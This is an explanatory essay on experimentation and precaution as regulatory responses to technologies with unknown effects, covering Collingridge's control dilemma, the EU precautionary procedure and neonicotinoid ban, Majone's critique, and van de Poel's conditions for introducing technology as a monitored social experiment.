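# Experimentation and Precaution as Responses to Unknown Technological Effects

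## Two ways to act when a technology's effects are unknown

Regulators can respond to a new technology whose effects are not yet known with experimentation or precaution. Experimentation means allowing the technology into use gradually, monitoring the results, and changing the technology or its terms of use as evidence comes in. Precaution means restricting it, wholly or partly, until research or time makes its effects clearer. Regulators have faced this choice with refrigerants, antibiotics in animal feed, nuclear reactors and genetically engineered organisms, and now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

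In practice the two approaches overlap. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, points out that a precautionary measure can be a licence, a label or a monitoring requirement as easily as a ban, and a licence with monitoring can look much like an experiment. The difference is that experimentation lets the technology spread slowly while people are still learning about its effects, whereas precaution mostly keeps it from spreading during that time.

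Most new products call for neither experimentation nor precaution. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer display worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for over fifty years, and from that experience they have learned a good deal about reactors but very little about storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

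### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar distinction between roulette and matters about which "we simply do not know," such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention.

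Keynes could name the events he could not predict. With a new technology even that may be impossible, so writers on the subject add a third state, ignorance. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on environmental and health hazards, gives an example of each state. Under risk, decision-makers know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Asbestos has been in this category since about 1965, because its link to lung cancer and other diseases is well established. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities. From 1969 regulators knew that antibiotics in animal feed might lead to resistance in people, but not how likely this was. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Before 1974 nobody had considered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators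 and spray cans, might cause an ozone hole, because no scientist had proposed a mechanism by which they could deplete the ozone layer.

The same substance can move from one state to another. The agency also lists asbestos under ignorance for the years before 1959, when the danger of mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs) was still unknown. The agency's chapter *Twelve late lessons* separates societal ignorance, where nobody knows, from institutional ignorance, where somebody knows but the people deciding do not. Better communication can remedy institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance requires research and enough variety among technologies that people have alternatives when a surprise arrives.

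Ignorance does particular damage to cost-benefit analysis. In the ordinary version an analyst lists the possible outcomes, gives each a value *v* and a probability *p*, and adds up the products:

expected net benefit = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

A hypothetical coolant is certain to bring benefits worth 100 and may poison people, a harm valued at 1,000. If the chance of poisoning is 2 per cent, the expected net benefit is 100 − 20 = 80. If nobody knows the chance, an analyst can still show that the coolant is worth having as long as the chance is below 10 per cent, and people can debate whether it is. But if the coolant also destroys ozone and nobody has thought of that, the calculation leaves it out and still gives 80. Further work on the poisoning figures will not reveal the omission.

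CFCs came close to this case. They were fairly inert and less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced, so a careful comparison at the time could well have favoured them. Adding a line for "everything else" would not fix the comparison, because the analyst has no grounds for giving it a probability or a value. Even whether the value should be positive or negative is unknown, since, as Stirling notes, surprises can be pleasant. Any number the analyst enters will mostly reflect their temperament. Keynes thought that people who have to act do something like this anyway, and behave as though they had properly weighted and added up the advantages and disadvantages.

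### The control dilemma

Waiting for the facts often fails, as David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

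His example, retold by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 designers could easily have altered it, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found the car very hard to change. By then it had become entrenched. Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habits and dependence that makes a technology hard to withdraw. Much of it comes from interdependence. Once roads, fuel supplies and suburbs have grown up around the car, changing the car means changing them as well.

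Precaution addresses the early half of the dilemma, the shortage of knowledge. Authorities restrict a technology while it is still easy to change, without the proof of harm that Collingridge expected them to lack. The restriction delays entrenchment and gives researchers time, but it cannot supply knowledge that comes only from use. Supporters of experimentation focus on the late half, the loss of control. They accept that some effects will appear only after people start using the technology, and they try to keep it changeable until then by introducing it in small steps and watching closely.

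Supporters of experimentation sometimes go further and argue that trying to anticipate a technology's effects early is a mistake. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog commentary on van de Poel, argues that both cost-benefit studies and precaution make early effects seem more knowable than they are. Van de Poel himself worries that thrilling but improbable scenarios draw attention away from more ordinary questions about nanotechnology. One such scenario is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. The complaint applies to regulators who restrict a technology because of a vivid story, but it is much weaker against those who restrict one because it is new, long-lasting and widely dispersed, without claiming to know what it will do.

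Collingridge concentrated on the later problem, that established technologies are hard to change. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little expense. Genus and Stirling report that he found technologies hard to correct when they had long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and depended on specialised infrastructure. A system of many small plants is easier to change than one of a few very large plants, but it loses some economies of scale.

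Croy objects that this advice doesn't tell a developer how much to spend on making a technology easy to correct. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be trivial, as they might. Under complete ignorance, Croy sees no more reason to choose the correctable design than to draw lots. But he argues that ignorance is rarely complete. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology in some ways, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

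The objection seems right, since somebody has to guess how bad the mistakes could be before paying for ways to correct them. But it also applies to precaution, because restricting a technology means forgoing benefits. The European Environment Agency, which favours precaution, acknowledges that too much of it deprives society of innovations and lines of scientific inquiry.

### Where the two responses come from

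People argued for experiments in public life long before anyone applied the idea to technology. Van de Poel recounts that the American philosopher John Dewey called introducing a policy a kind of experiment and treated moral principles as hypotheses to test in new situations. Karl Popper based his argument on the limits of prediction. He wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge helps to shape history and that nobody can predict what people will come to know. According to a reference entry on *piecemeal social engineering*, he concluded that reformers can rationally defend only small changes that they keep amending in the light of experience.

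The political scientist Charles Lindblom came to much the same view by considering how officials make policy. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator who must set policy on inflation by ranking every relevant value, listing every possible policy from strict central control to a completely free market, and comparing them all. No administrator can do this for complex problems. Instead, officials make what Lindblom called "successive limited comparisons", weighing a few options at a time that are close to what already exists and trying again when the results disappoint. Collingridge drew on both Popper and Lindblom in his work on technology. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote on technical risk, also argued that efforts to prevent every danger in advance often weaken a society's ability to cope with surprises.

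The German sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) then shifted the emphasis in *Society as a laboratory*, focusing less on recommending experiments than on showing that societies were already subject to them. They argued that scientists are allowed unusual freedom to make mistakes on the understanding that what happens in the laboratory can be reversed or interrupted, or has effects too small to matter outside. A new technology in general use does not meet these conditions, but some questions cannot be settled any other way. For example, only releasing engineered bacteria will finally show whether they harm the environment.

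One of their cases concerns the American nuclear industry. A major 1974 safety study did not consider that burning cable insulation could start a serious accident. In 1975, workers using a candle to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Engineers then ran simulations that assumed a candle might be dangerous, and found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors. Simulation could expose these weaknesses, but before the fire nobody had known what to simulate.

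Krohn and Weyer called such cases "real-life experiments". Other writers use "social experiment" for the introduction of a technology into society when people can learn some of its effects only from its use there. Martin and Schinzinger had already described engineering as a form of social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. Van de Poel proposed ethical conditions for such experiments, adapted from medical research. Kroes, however, argues in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that introducing a technology is not an experiment as natural and social scientists use the term. Krohn and Weyer had already answered part of this objection. They admitted that researchers lose some control over conditions outside the laboratory, and they reserved the word for cases with hypotheses, arrangements for observing effects and an organised research process.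 They called cases without these features "hazardous evolutionary changes". Their criteria are useful for checking whether a company's or ministry's product launch is an experiment when it is described as one.

Precaution has a shorter history, and much of it is legal. Stirling traces it from the first international efforts at environmental protection in the 1970s to West German environmental policy in the 1980s, where it matured as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (*Vorsorge* means roughly "care taken in advance"). Environmentalists and public health advocates got the principle into a series of international agreements, and in 1992 it became Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. More states, including the United States, have accepted that version than any other.

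Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how serious a threat must be, how much evidence should trigger action or what the action should be. Other versions are stricter, and some shift the burden of proof onto whoever wants to proceed. "The precautionary principle" is therefore best read as the name of a family of rules, all of which permit or require protective action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. The precautionary principle became a general principle of law in the European Union, and the European Commission set out a procedure for applying it.

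### Four questions for the decision-maker

People who cannot list a technology's outcomes may still know a fair amount about it. Before 1974 nobody could have named the ozone hole as an effect of CFCs, but *Twelve late lessons* notes that chemists knew CFCs were artificial, persistent and quick to disperse. They could have worked out that any problem would take many years to go away. Such facts also partly answer Croy's objection, since they give a rough idea of how much harm an unknown mistake could do. They bear on four questions.

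1. Can anyone undo the harm? A company can recall a faulty product. It cannot recall a persistent chemical from the sea, and a collapsed fish stock may recover slowly or never.

2. Can anyone contain it? A trial in one town leaves other towns for comparison and for refuge. When a hazard is global, the trial takes in everybody and there is no second planet to serve as the control.

3. Will the harm appear early enough for people to act on it? Diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women, affected their patients' children. Early appearance also depends on somebody looking. During the British epidemic of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, the government went on citing the absence of evidence of harm at a time when nobody was seeking any.

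4. Can people learn anything useful without wide use? Laboratory work, simulation, animal tests and small trials all take time, and a restriction provides it. How much of what nobody yet knows could they actually bring to light?

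## Imposing and reviewing a precautionary restriction

A restriction gives researchers time, but officials still have to decide when to impose it, how far it should go and when to lift it. The European Commission, which proposes European Union laws and adopts many of the detailed rules under them, set out a procedure for these decisions in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Member governments had asked for clear guidelines, and the Commission also wanted to answer trading partners who suspected that Europeans were using precaution to keep out foreign goods.

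### From a suspected harm to a decision

The procedure begins when somebody identifies a possible harmful effect. Scientists then assess it in four steps, as completely as the data allow. For an insecticide suspected of killing bees, they would ask what the substance might do to a bee (hazard identification), how bad the effect is at a given dose (hazard characterisation), how much of it bees encounter in the fields (appraisal of exposure) and, from these, how likely and how severe the damage is (risk characterisation). They should also report what they do not know, and whether the damage would be lasting, delayed or reversible.

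Officials may invoke the precautionary principle only if this work cannot determine the risk but gives reasonable grounds for concern. The procedure therefore works better for suspected risks than for those nobody has thought of, and it could not have protected the ozone layer from CFCs before scientists first raised that concern in 1974.

Scientists also take precautions, such as applying a safety factor when they use animal experiments to work out an acceptable daily intake for people. The Commission treats this as part of the scientific assessment and reserves the precautionary principle for the officials who receive the assessment. Those officials need the principle most when the data are too limited for scientists to apply a safety factor.

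Whether to act is a political decision, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Officials should consider what might happen if they do nothing, involve the interested parties as early as possible, and take account of a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible. They may then ban the product, fund research, warn the public or leave things as they are.

### What a restriction must satisfy

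If officials decide to act, the Commission expects the measure to meet six requirements.

1. It must be proportionate to the level of protection that officials have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. They should consider milder options, such as tighter controls or lower exposure, although a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

2. It must not discriminate. Officials should treat comparable situations alike and may not arbitrarily treat a product differently because of where it comes from.

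3. It must be consistent with measures already in force in similar areas where the scientific data are complete.

4. Officials must base it on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. This includes an economic analysis where one is feasible, but also such matters as public acceptability, and health counts for more than economic considerations.

5. It must be open to review as new scientific data arrive.

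6. It must be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The first five apply to all risk management, so invoking precaution does not excuse officials from any of them.

The Commission sets no general time limit on precautionary measures. A measure stays in force as long as the data remain incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. Meanwhile, research must continue, and officials must re-examine the measure in light of the results and the measure's own effects. Leaving the duration open makes sense because nobody can say in advance how long the research will take. But data on living things are nearly always incomplete in some respect, so officials who would rather not revisit a restriction can usually find a reason to keep it. The Commission allows deadlines but doesn't require them. A sunset clause, under which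 a rule lapses on a set date unless renewed, would put more pressure on officials to review it.

### Who has to produce the evidence

EU law requires medicines, pesticides and food additives to be approved before sale, and treats them as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, a consumer, a campaign group or a public authority has to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can move that burden of proof to the producer or importer, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule and wants officials to decide case by case. It allows the shift because companies with money at stake have a motive to pay for the research.

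The burden of proof is also one of the main differences between weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. The standard weak version is the Rio Declaration of 1992, and the standard strong one is the Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. The Commission's version falls between them.

| | Rio | Wingspread | Commission |
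|---|---|---|---|
| Threat required | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Reasonable grounds for concern that effects may exceed the chosen level of protection |
| What authorities must do | Not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay | Take precautionary measures | Decide whether to act |
| Costs | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Officials compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting |
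| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity | Case by case, unless the law requires prior approval |

*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a briefing for the European Parliament, distinguishes three readings of the principle. In the minimal reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the median reading, it justifies action even before the link between cause and effect is fully established. In the maximal reading, authorities must regulate until the absence of a hazard is proven. The Rio Declaration fits the minimal reading, and the Wingspread Statement goes beyond the median one by making action a duty.

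In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union observed that science can rarely prove the absence of all risk, so officials cannot demand such proof before relaxing a restriction. Critics accuse precaution of paralysing decisions because its maximal reading, which requires that proof, would keep almost everything off the market if taken literally. The court also ruled out restrictions based on conjecture that no scientist has checked.

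### The duty to seek evidence in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have accepted a similar duty in the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, or SPS Agreement, which covers trade restrictions meant to protect human, animal or plant health. A government must normally support such a restriction with scientific evidence, but Article 5.7 makes an exception where the evidence is insufficient.

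In a dispute over Japan's rules on agricultural imports, the WTO's Appellate Body identified four conditions for provisional measures in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. To adopt a measure, a government must show that the scientific information is insufficient and that it has used the relevant information available. To keep the measure, it must seek the information needed for a more objective risk assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. A government that fails any of the four conditions breaches the article. The length of a reasonable time varies with the case and depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get.

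The SPS Agreement requires the government that imposes the restriction to seek evidence. The Commission's procedure lets officials pass much of that work to the producer, who may know the product best but also has a stake in the result.

### The neonicotinoid case

The EU's restrictions on neonicotinoid insecticides show how the procedure works. Neonicotinoids spread through a plant's tissues, so coating the seed can protect the growing crop, but traces can also reach its nectar and pollen. The EU approved clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid between 2006 and 2008. The German company Bayer sold clothianidin and imidacloprid in the EU, and the Swiss company Syngenta sold thiamethoxam.

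In 2008 and 2009 misuse of the products killed honeybee colonies in several member states. National governments imposed restrictions, and in 2010 the Commission tightened the terms of approval. Three studies published in early 2012 then raised the concern that doses too small to kill a bee might still damage the colony. They reported that fewer foraging honeybees returned to the hive and bumblebee colonies developed less well.

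The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks, to examine the two newest studies and to reassess the insecticides by the end of 2012. EFSA reported in June that the concentrations in the experiments were higher than bees normally encounter in nectar, and called for research at other doses. When EFSA warned that it might not finish the full assessment on time, the Commission kept the deadline but limited the task to the three substances when used as seed treatments or granules.

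In January 2013 EFSA found high acute risks to bees from dust released during sowing and from residues in the nectar and pollen of some crops. It found a similar risk from sap droplets exuded by maize treated with thiamethoxam. It also listed many data gaps, including the long-term survival of colonies and the effects on pollinators other than honeybees.

The legal test had also changed. Since June 2011, EU law had required producers to show either that honeybees' exposure would be negligible or that there would be no unacceptable effects on colonies. The insecticides therefore failed partly because scientists knew more and partly because the standard was higher.

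The member states' representatives could not reach the required majority, so the Commission adopted the restrictions itself on 24 May 2013. It banned most uses on around 100 crops, including oilseed rape, sunflowers and maize, and all amateur use. Farmers could still use the insecticides in greenhouses, spray many of the listed crops after flowering, and sow treated cereal seed from July to December.

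Bayer and Syngenta sued, arguing in part that the Commission had gone further than EFSA's assessment, which did not cover spraying on leaves. The Commission replied that some of the spray would land on the soil, where roots could take it up and carry it through the plant. The General Court accepted this, but thought the studies too weak to support a second argument about movement down the plant. It also upheld the ban on amateur use. In a survey that Bayer submitted, 34 per cent of people said they read pesticide labels only "sometimes" or "never".

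The Commission's examination of costs and benefits was brief and rested largely on a note to the responsible commissioner dated 21 January 2013, five days after EFSA published its conclusions. In an annex, the Commission listed the main findings of an economic study that the companies had supplied and admitted that it had no complete overview of the alternative products. The judges thought this was enough. They held that officials need only learn the likely effects and take them into account, because the figures needed for a precise calculation are unknown in cases where precaution applies. Those figures are indeed unknown, but a rough estimate of what farmers would spray instead would not have required them, and the choice of substitute also mattered for the bees.

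Because the companies already had approval, the General Court placed the burden of proof on the Commission, which had to show that the insecticides no longer met the conditions for approval. It could do so with solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt, without settling the scientific question. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) that once the Commission has done this, the company must again prove that its product meets the conditions. The Court of Justice also rejected Bayer's claim that the Commission should have waited for the company to fill the gaps in the data. The General Court had conceded that a longer assessment might have shown that some suspected risks did not exist, but it accepted this as a consequence of acting promptly.

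**New evidence and review.** In the 2013 regulation, the Commission committed to start reviewing new evidence within two years and ordered the producers to submit data on several of the gaps by the end of 2014. EFSA later issued an open call for data and searched the published research.

Some of the most informative new evidence came from experiments in working fields. In a 2015 paper in *Nature*, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues compared Swedish oilseed rape fields sown with treated and untreated seed. Wild bees were scarcer near the treated fields and bumblebee colonies grew less, but the researchers found no clear effect on honeybee colonies. In 2017 Ben Woodcock and colleagues published a larger trial in *Science*, with sites in Britain, Germany and Hungary. Bayer and Syngenta paid for most of it. The trial found harm to honeybees in Hungary and Britain but not in Germany, and wild bees reproduced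 less where residues in their nests were higher. Both companies disputed the researchers' interpretation.

EFSA published its new assessment in February 2018 and concluded that most uses posed a risk to honeybees or wild bees. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports that the member states voted in April to extend the ban to all field crops, exempting only permanent greenhouses. The Commission adopted the new rules on 29 May, twelve days after the General Court had upheld the old ones. Bayer appealed against that judgment but did not challenge the stricter rules.

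The review was a genuine scientific exercise. Companies, universities and public agencies all contributed evidence, EFSA looked at bees it had barely been able to assess in 2013, and the Commission changed the measure as a result. But the review was slow, with EFSA's answer coming nearly five years after the first restriction. It was also narrow, because EFSA's task was to judge the risk from the insecticides, not to find out whether bees had fared better since 2013 or what farmers had used instead. The Commission's own guidelines call for following up a measure's impact as well as the science behind it.

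The outdoor ban also did not end outdoor use, because EU law lets national governments authorise pesticides temporarily in an emergency. France allowed neonicotinoid seed coatings for up to three years after an aphid-borne virus badly damaged its sugar beet, and in December 2020 EFSA said it would examine 21 such authorisations across the EU, as Bloomberg's *Bayer Loses Fight Over Chemicals EU Blamed for Killing Bees* (2021) reported. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a Belgian case, that governments could not use emergency authorisations to permit seed treatments that the EU had expressly banned.

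### How far the courts enforce the procedure

The Commission issued its procedure as guidance, which cannot change the EU treaties or legislation. The precautionary principle has more legal force because it is a general principle of EU law. EU courts use the Commission's guidance to define the steps of a risk assessment and to check whether officials have examined costs and benefits. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, still presents the guidance as common guidelines. In 2002 the EU also included provisional measures in its general food law and required their review within a reasonable time.

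On the day it upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, the General Court struck down most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. This omission itself breached the precautionary principle, according to the General Court of the European Union's press release on the two judgments, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). The contrast with the neonicotinoid case suggests that officials can keep this assessment short but cannot skip it.

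The 2021 appeal judgment slightly weakens even that conclusion. The Court of Justice noted that the pesticide law expressly requires only a risk assessment, and it left open whether the Commission has a separate duty to weigh costs and benefits. In general, the courts give officials wide discretion and intervene when they find a manifest error, a misuse of power or a breach of procedure. They can make officials follow the required steps but do not redo the scientific or political judgement.

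### Majone's objection

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues in *What Price Safety?* (2002) that the precautionary principle has no sound logical basis. He compares it to the minimax rule in decision theory, under which people choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If his two possible actions are allowing a substance and restricting it, his example looks like this, with losses measured in deaths.

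| | Substance harmful (probability *p*) | Substance harmless (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 0 |
| Restrict | 1 | 1 |

Allowing the substance causes at worst 10 deaths and restricting it causes at worst 1, so the minimax rule favours restriction whatever the probability *p* of the 10 deaths. But the expected number of deaths from allowing it is 10*p*, which exceeds 1 only if *p* is above 0.1. If *p* is 0.01, following the rule means accepting one certain death to avoid an expected 0.1. Majone then lowers the 10 deaths to 1.1. The rule still favours restriction, even though allowing the substance now leads to fewer expected deaths for any *p* below about 0.91.

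Defenders of precaution can reply that nobody knows *p*. Majone answers that people who have no idea which outcome will occur should treat all outcomes as equally likely, which gives each outcome a probability. This is the weakest part of his argument, because the probabilities depend on how people divide up the outcomes. If they choose "harmful" and "harmless", the probability of "harmless" is one half. If they split "harmful" into harm to honeybees and harm to wild bees, it falls to one third without any new evidence.

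Officials have to consider the costs of restriction as well as the danger, so the Commission's procedure is not a minimax rule either. But Majone identifies an inconsistency in it. Officials must compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and not acting, which they can hardly do if they have no idea of the probabilities.

Majone also asks where caution should stop. A regulator can assume that there is no safe dose, then test the most sensitive species, and then the most sensitive strain of that species, until only zero exposure seems acceptable. The Commission rules out zero risk as a goal but treats the level of protection, and therefore the stopping point, as a political choice. Majone objects that officials who can adjust that level at will can justify any measure.

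He worries most about this freedom in trade. In 1985 the EU banned growth hormones in livestock farming, which shut out American and Canadian beef from treated cattle. Its own scientific experts had found no significant harm from hormones used according to good veterinary practice. When the Commission considered relaxing the ban, the European Parliament objected, and the Commission cancelled the experts' remaining meetings. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won, because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment that addressed the specific risk at issue. The EU argued that the precautionary principle applied across the whole SPS Agreement, but the Appellate Body refused to let the principle override the agreement's other obligations.

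The Commission's main safeguards against such cases are the requirements for a prior scientific evaluation, non-discrimination and consistency. These would have made the hormone ban harder to defend, but they do less to prevent Majone's other example, a strict limit that the Commission proposed in the late 1990s on aflatoxins, carcinogens that occur in peanuts and other crops. World Bank economists estimated that, compared with the international standard, the limit would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64 per cent, or about $700 million a year. It would prevent less than one death a year in the EU. Such a limit can apply equally to everyone and still burden mainly foreign farmers, and in its guidelines the Commission asks officials to count only the cost "to the Community". The neonicotinoid restrictions are a poor test of the protectionism charge because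 the companies that lost sales were European.

Majone would reserve the precautionary principle for a narrower set of cases, mainly those with an imminent danger of irreversible damage. In those cases the possible losses may have no upper limit, and nobody can calculate an expected value. The neonicotinoid restrictions might not have qualified, because farmers can stop using an insecticide and many bee populations can probably recover.

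## Introducing a technology as a monitored experiment

The Commission's procedure starts when somebody suspects a particular harm, such as damage to bees, so it can miss harms that nobody anticipated. Van de Poel sees the same limitation in most appraisals of new technologies. Evidence-based regulators act on effects scientists can demonstrate, and precautionary regulators also act on scenarios of unknown probability, but both have to anticipate an effect before they can respond to it.

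Sunscreens had a minor unexpected effect of this kind. By 2010 manufacturers had been selling sunscreens with nanoparticles of titanium dioxide for more than a decade. The particles, usually defined as smaller than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, block ultraviolet light, but the same light can make them chemically reactive. A few years after the sunscreens went on sale, the company BlueScope Steel investigated defects in painted steel roofs and concluded that titanium dioxide from the installers' sunscreen had caused the paint to weather (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, *Sunscreens with Titanium Dioxide (TiO2) Nano-Particles*, 2010). Toxicologists had been studying skin and lungs, so they had no reason to look for this effect.

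Careful prediction will not prevent every surprise, so van de Poel wants the people who introduce a technology to do so deliberately as a social experiment. But they would be experimenting on other people, and he asks when that is acceptable.

### Why individual consent is not the test

Martin and Schinzinger argue in their engineering ethics textbook that engineers should obtain informed consent, a rule they take from medicine. Doctors may enrol a patient in a trial only if the patient understands what it involves and agrees. Van de Poel gives three reasons why informed consent doesn't work for most technologies.

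First, developers often cannot identify everyone a technology may affect. They can ask the person who buys a sunscreen, but they can hardly ask everyone who later swims in the same lake.

Second, individual consent gives each person a veto. A patient who refuses to join a drug trial avoids the risk, and the trial continues without them. But a reactor meltdown or a chemical plant explosion endangers a whole area, so respecting one resident's refusal would mean abandoning the project, however large its benefits to everyone else.

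Third, the information may not exist. Doctors running a trial usually know at least which effects are possible, but the developers of a new technology may not.

Martin and Schinzinger proposed a form of group consent for cases in which nobody can identify the individuals affected. Developers would share the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand, and a group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel replies that they don't say whether this group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member can still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, the procedure may be fair, but it is doubtful whether it still counts as informed consent.

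His third reason is the weakest, because people can agree to take part in something whose effects are partly unknown if they are told so. The problems of identification and veto are harder to solve, and are enough to rule out individual consent as a general test. Van de Poel keeps the underlying principle of respect for people's autonomy and looks for other ways to honour it.

### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

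He starts from four principles that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine. Non-maleficence means not harming people, and beneficence means doing them good. Respect for autonomy means protecting their ability to choose for themselves. Justice means distributing risks and benefits fairly, protecting vulnerable people and using fair procedures.

To see what these principles require of an experimenter, van de Poel compared them with three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments; the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration; and the approval criteria in the Common Rule, which governs such research in the United States. He could match almost every article with one or more of the principles. The exceptions were a few articles that only explained the code and two that assigned a duty to a particular person.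 For those two, he added a principle of responsibility.

Van de Poel then adapted the requirements for medical research to technology. Some needed little change, such as the rule that researchers must first try other ways of gaining the knowledge. Others no longer made sense. Medical researchers must show a favourable balance of benefits and risks, which nobody can calculate when the risks are unknown, so he asked only for a reasonable expectation of benefit. A clinical trial is run by a trained experimenter, whereas companies, engineers, governments and users all take part in introducing a technology, so he asked them to divide the responsibilities clearly. He also replaced the ethics committee with a democratically legitimate body.

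He also left out the Helsinki Declaration's requirements to register a study publicly and publish its results. This looks like a mistake, because a company could then monitor its product closely and keep the findings to itself, even though society had borne the risk.

The result is a list of sixteen conditions, reworded here:

1. The people responsible have first used other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits.
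2. They monitor data and risks, with regard for privacy.
3. They are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society in to the technology.
7. They avoid experiments that undermine resilience, the ability to cope with the unexpected.
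8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.
9. It is clear who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, adapts and stops the experiment.
10. The experimental subjects receive information about it.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
12. The subjects can influence it at every stage, from setting it up to stopping it.
13. The subjects can withdraw.
14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology.
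15. The distribution of possible hazards and benefits is fair.
16. Harm is reversible or, where that is impossible, the victims receive compensation.

Conditions 1 to 7 come from non-maleficence, 8 and 9 from beneficence and responsibility, 10 to 13 from autonomy, and 14 to 16 mainly from justice. Jacobs and colleagues assessed the sunscreens before van de Poel drew up this list. They used four broader conditions he had proposed earlier and concluded that the sunscreens met none of them. Their evidence is also relevant to most of the sixteen.

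### Testing first, then watching, with the power to stop

A developer could meet the first condition by listing the open questions about a product and, for each, running a laboratory or field trial or explaining why only wider use can answer it. The sunscreen makers had plenty of research to cite. Jacobs and colleagues examined more than 150 laboratory studies of titanium dioxide nanoparticles, but most dealt with skin penetration, inhalation, reactivity in light and cell damage. Few covered swallowing or short-term ecological effects, although both can be studied before a product is widely sold.

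Many of the studies had also tested the wrong material. They used P25, a commercial catalyst whose particles have no coating to reduce their reactivity, whereas almost all sunscreen particles are coated and have a different, less reactive crystal structure. A large number of studies is therefore poor evidence that a developer has met the condition.

To meet the monitoring condition, somebody has to measure exposure and effects, preferably starting before the launch to provide a baseline. Outsiders also need a way to report effects that nobody thought to measure, like the damaged roofs. For sunscreens, Jacobs and colleagues found almost no surveillance after sale in Europe or the United States, no system for reporting adverse effects and no public figures on the quantities sold. Even a willing regulator would have struggled, because the available instruments were poor at telling manufactured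 nanoparticles from natural ones in water or soil. Jacobs and colleagues suggest adding tracers to the particles. Whether anyone can monitor a product may therefore depend on decisions its designers make years earlier.

The power to stop the experiment requires legal authority and a practical way to withdraw the product. Willingness to stop is harder to verify. The best evidence would be a written decision, made before the launch, about which findings will lead to a change or a halt and who will order it. That person should not work for the seller, who has a financial reason to doubt warnings. Van de Poel doesn't set thresholds for these decisions.

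### Keeping mistakes small and correctable

Containment covers familiar engineering measures, such as safety margins and physical barriers, which guard mainly against known hazards but can also limit unknown ones. The sunscreen particles were badly contained, because they wash off when people swim or bathe, and wastewater plants are poorly suited to removing them. Jacobs and colleagues propose making the particles biodegradable or fixing them inside larger particles that ordinary treatment can catch. One company already sold sunscreen particles embedded in silica beads.

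Deliberate scaling means starting with a limited area or group and deciding what to find out before expanding. A sunscreen maker could have sold its product in one coastal region and compared the water at beaches there with water elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that the sunscreens instead became a large experiment in which "no data is being gathered and no learning takes place."

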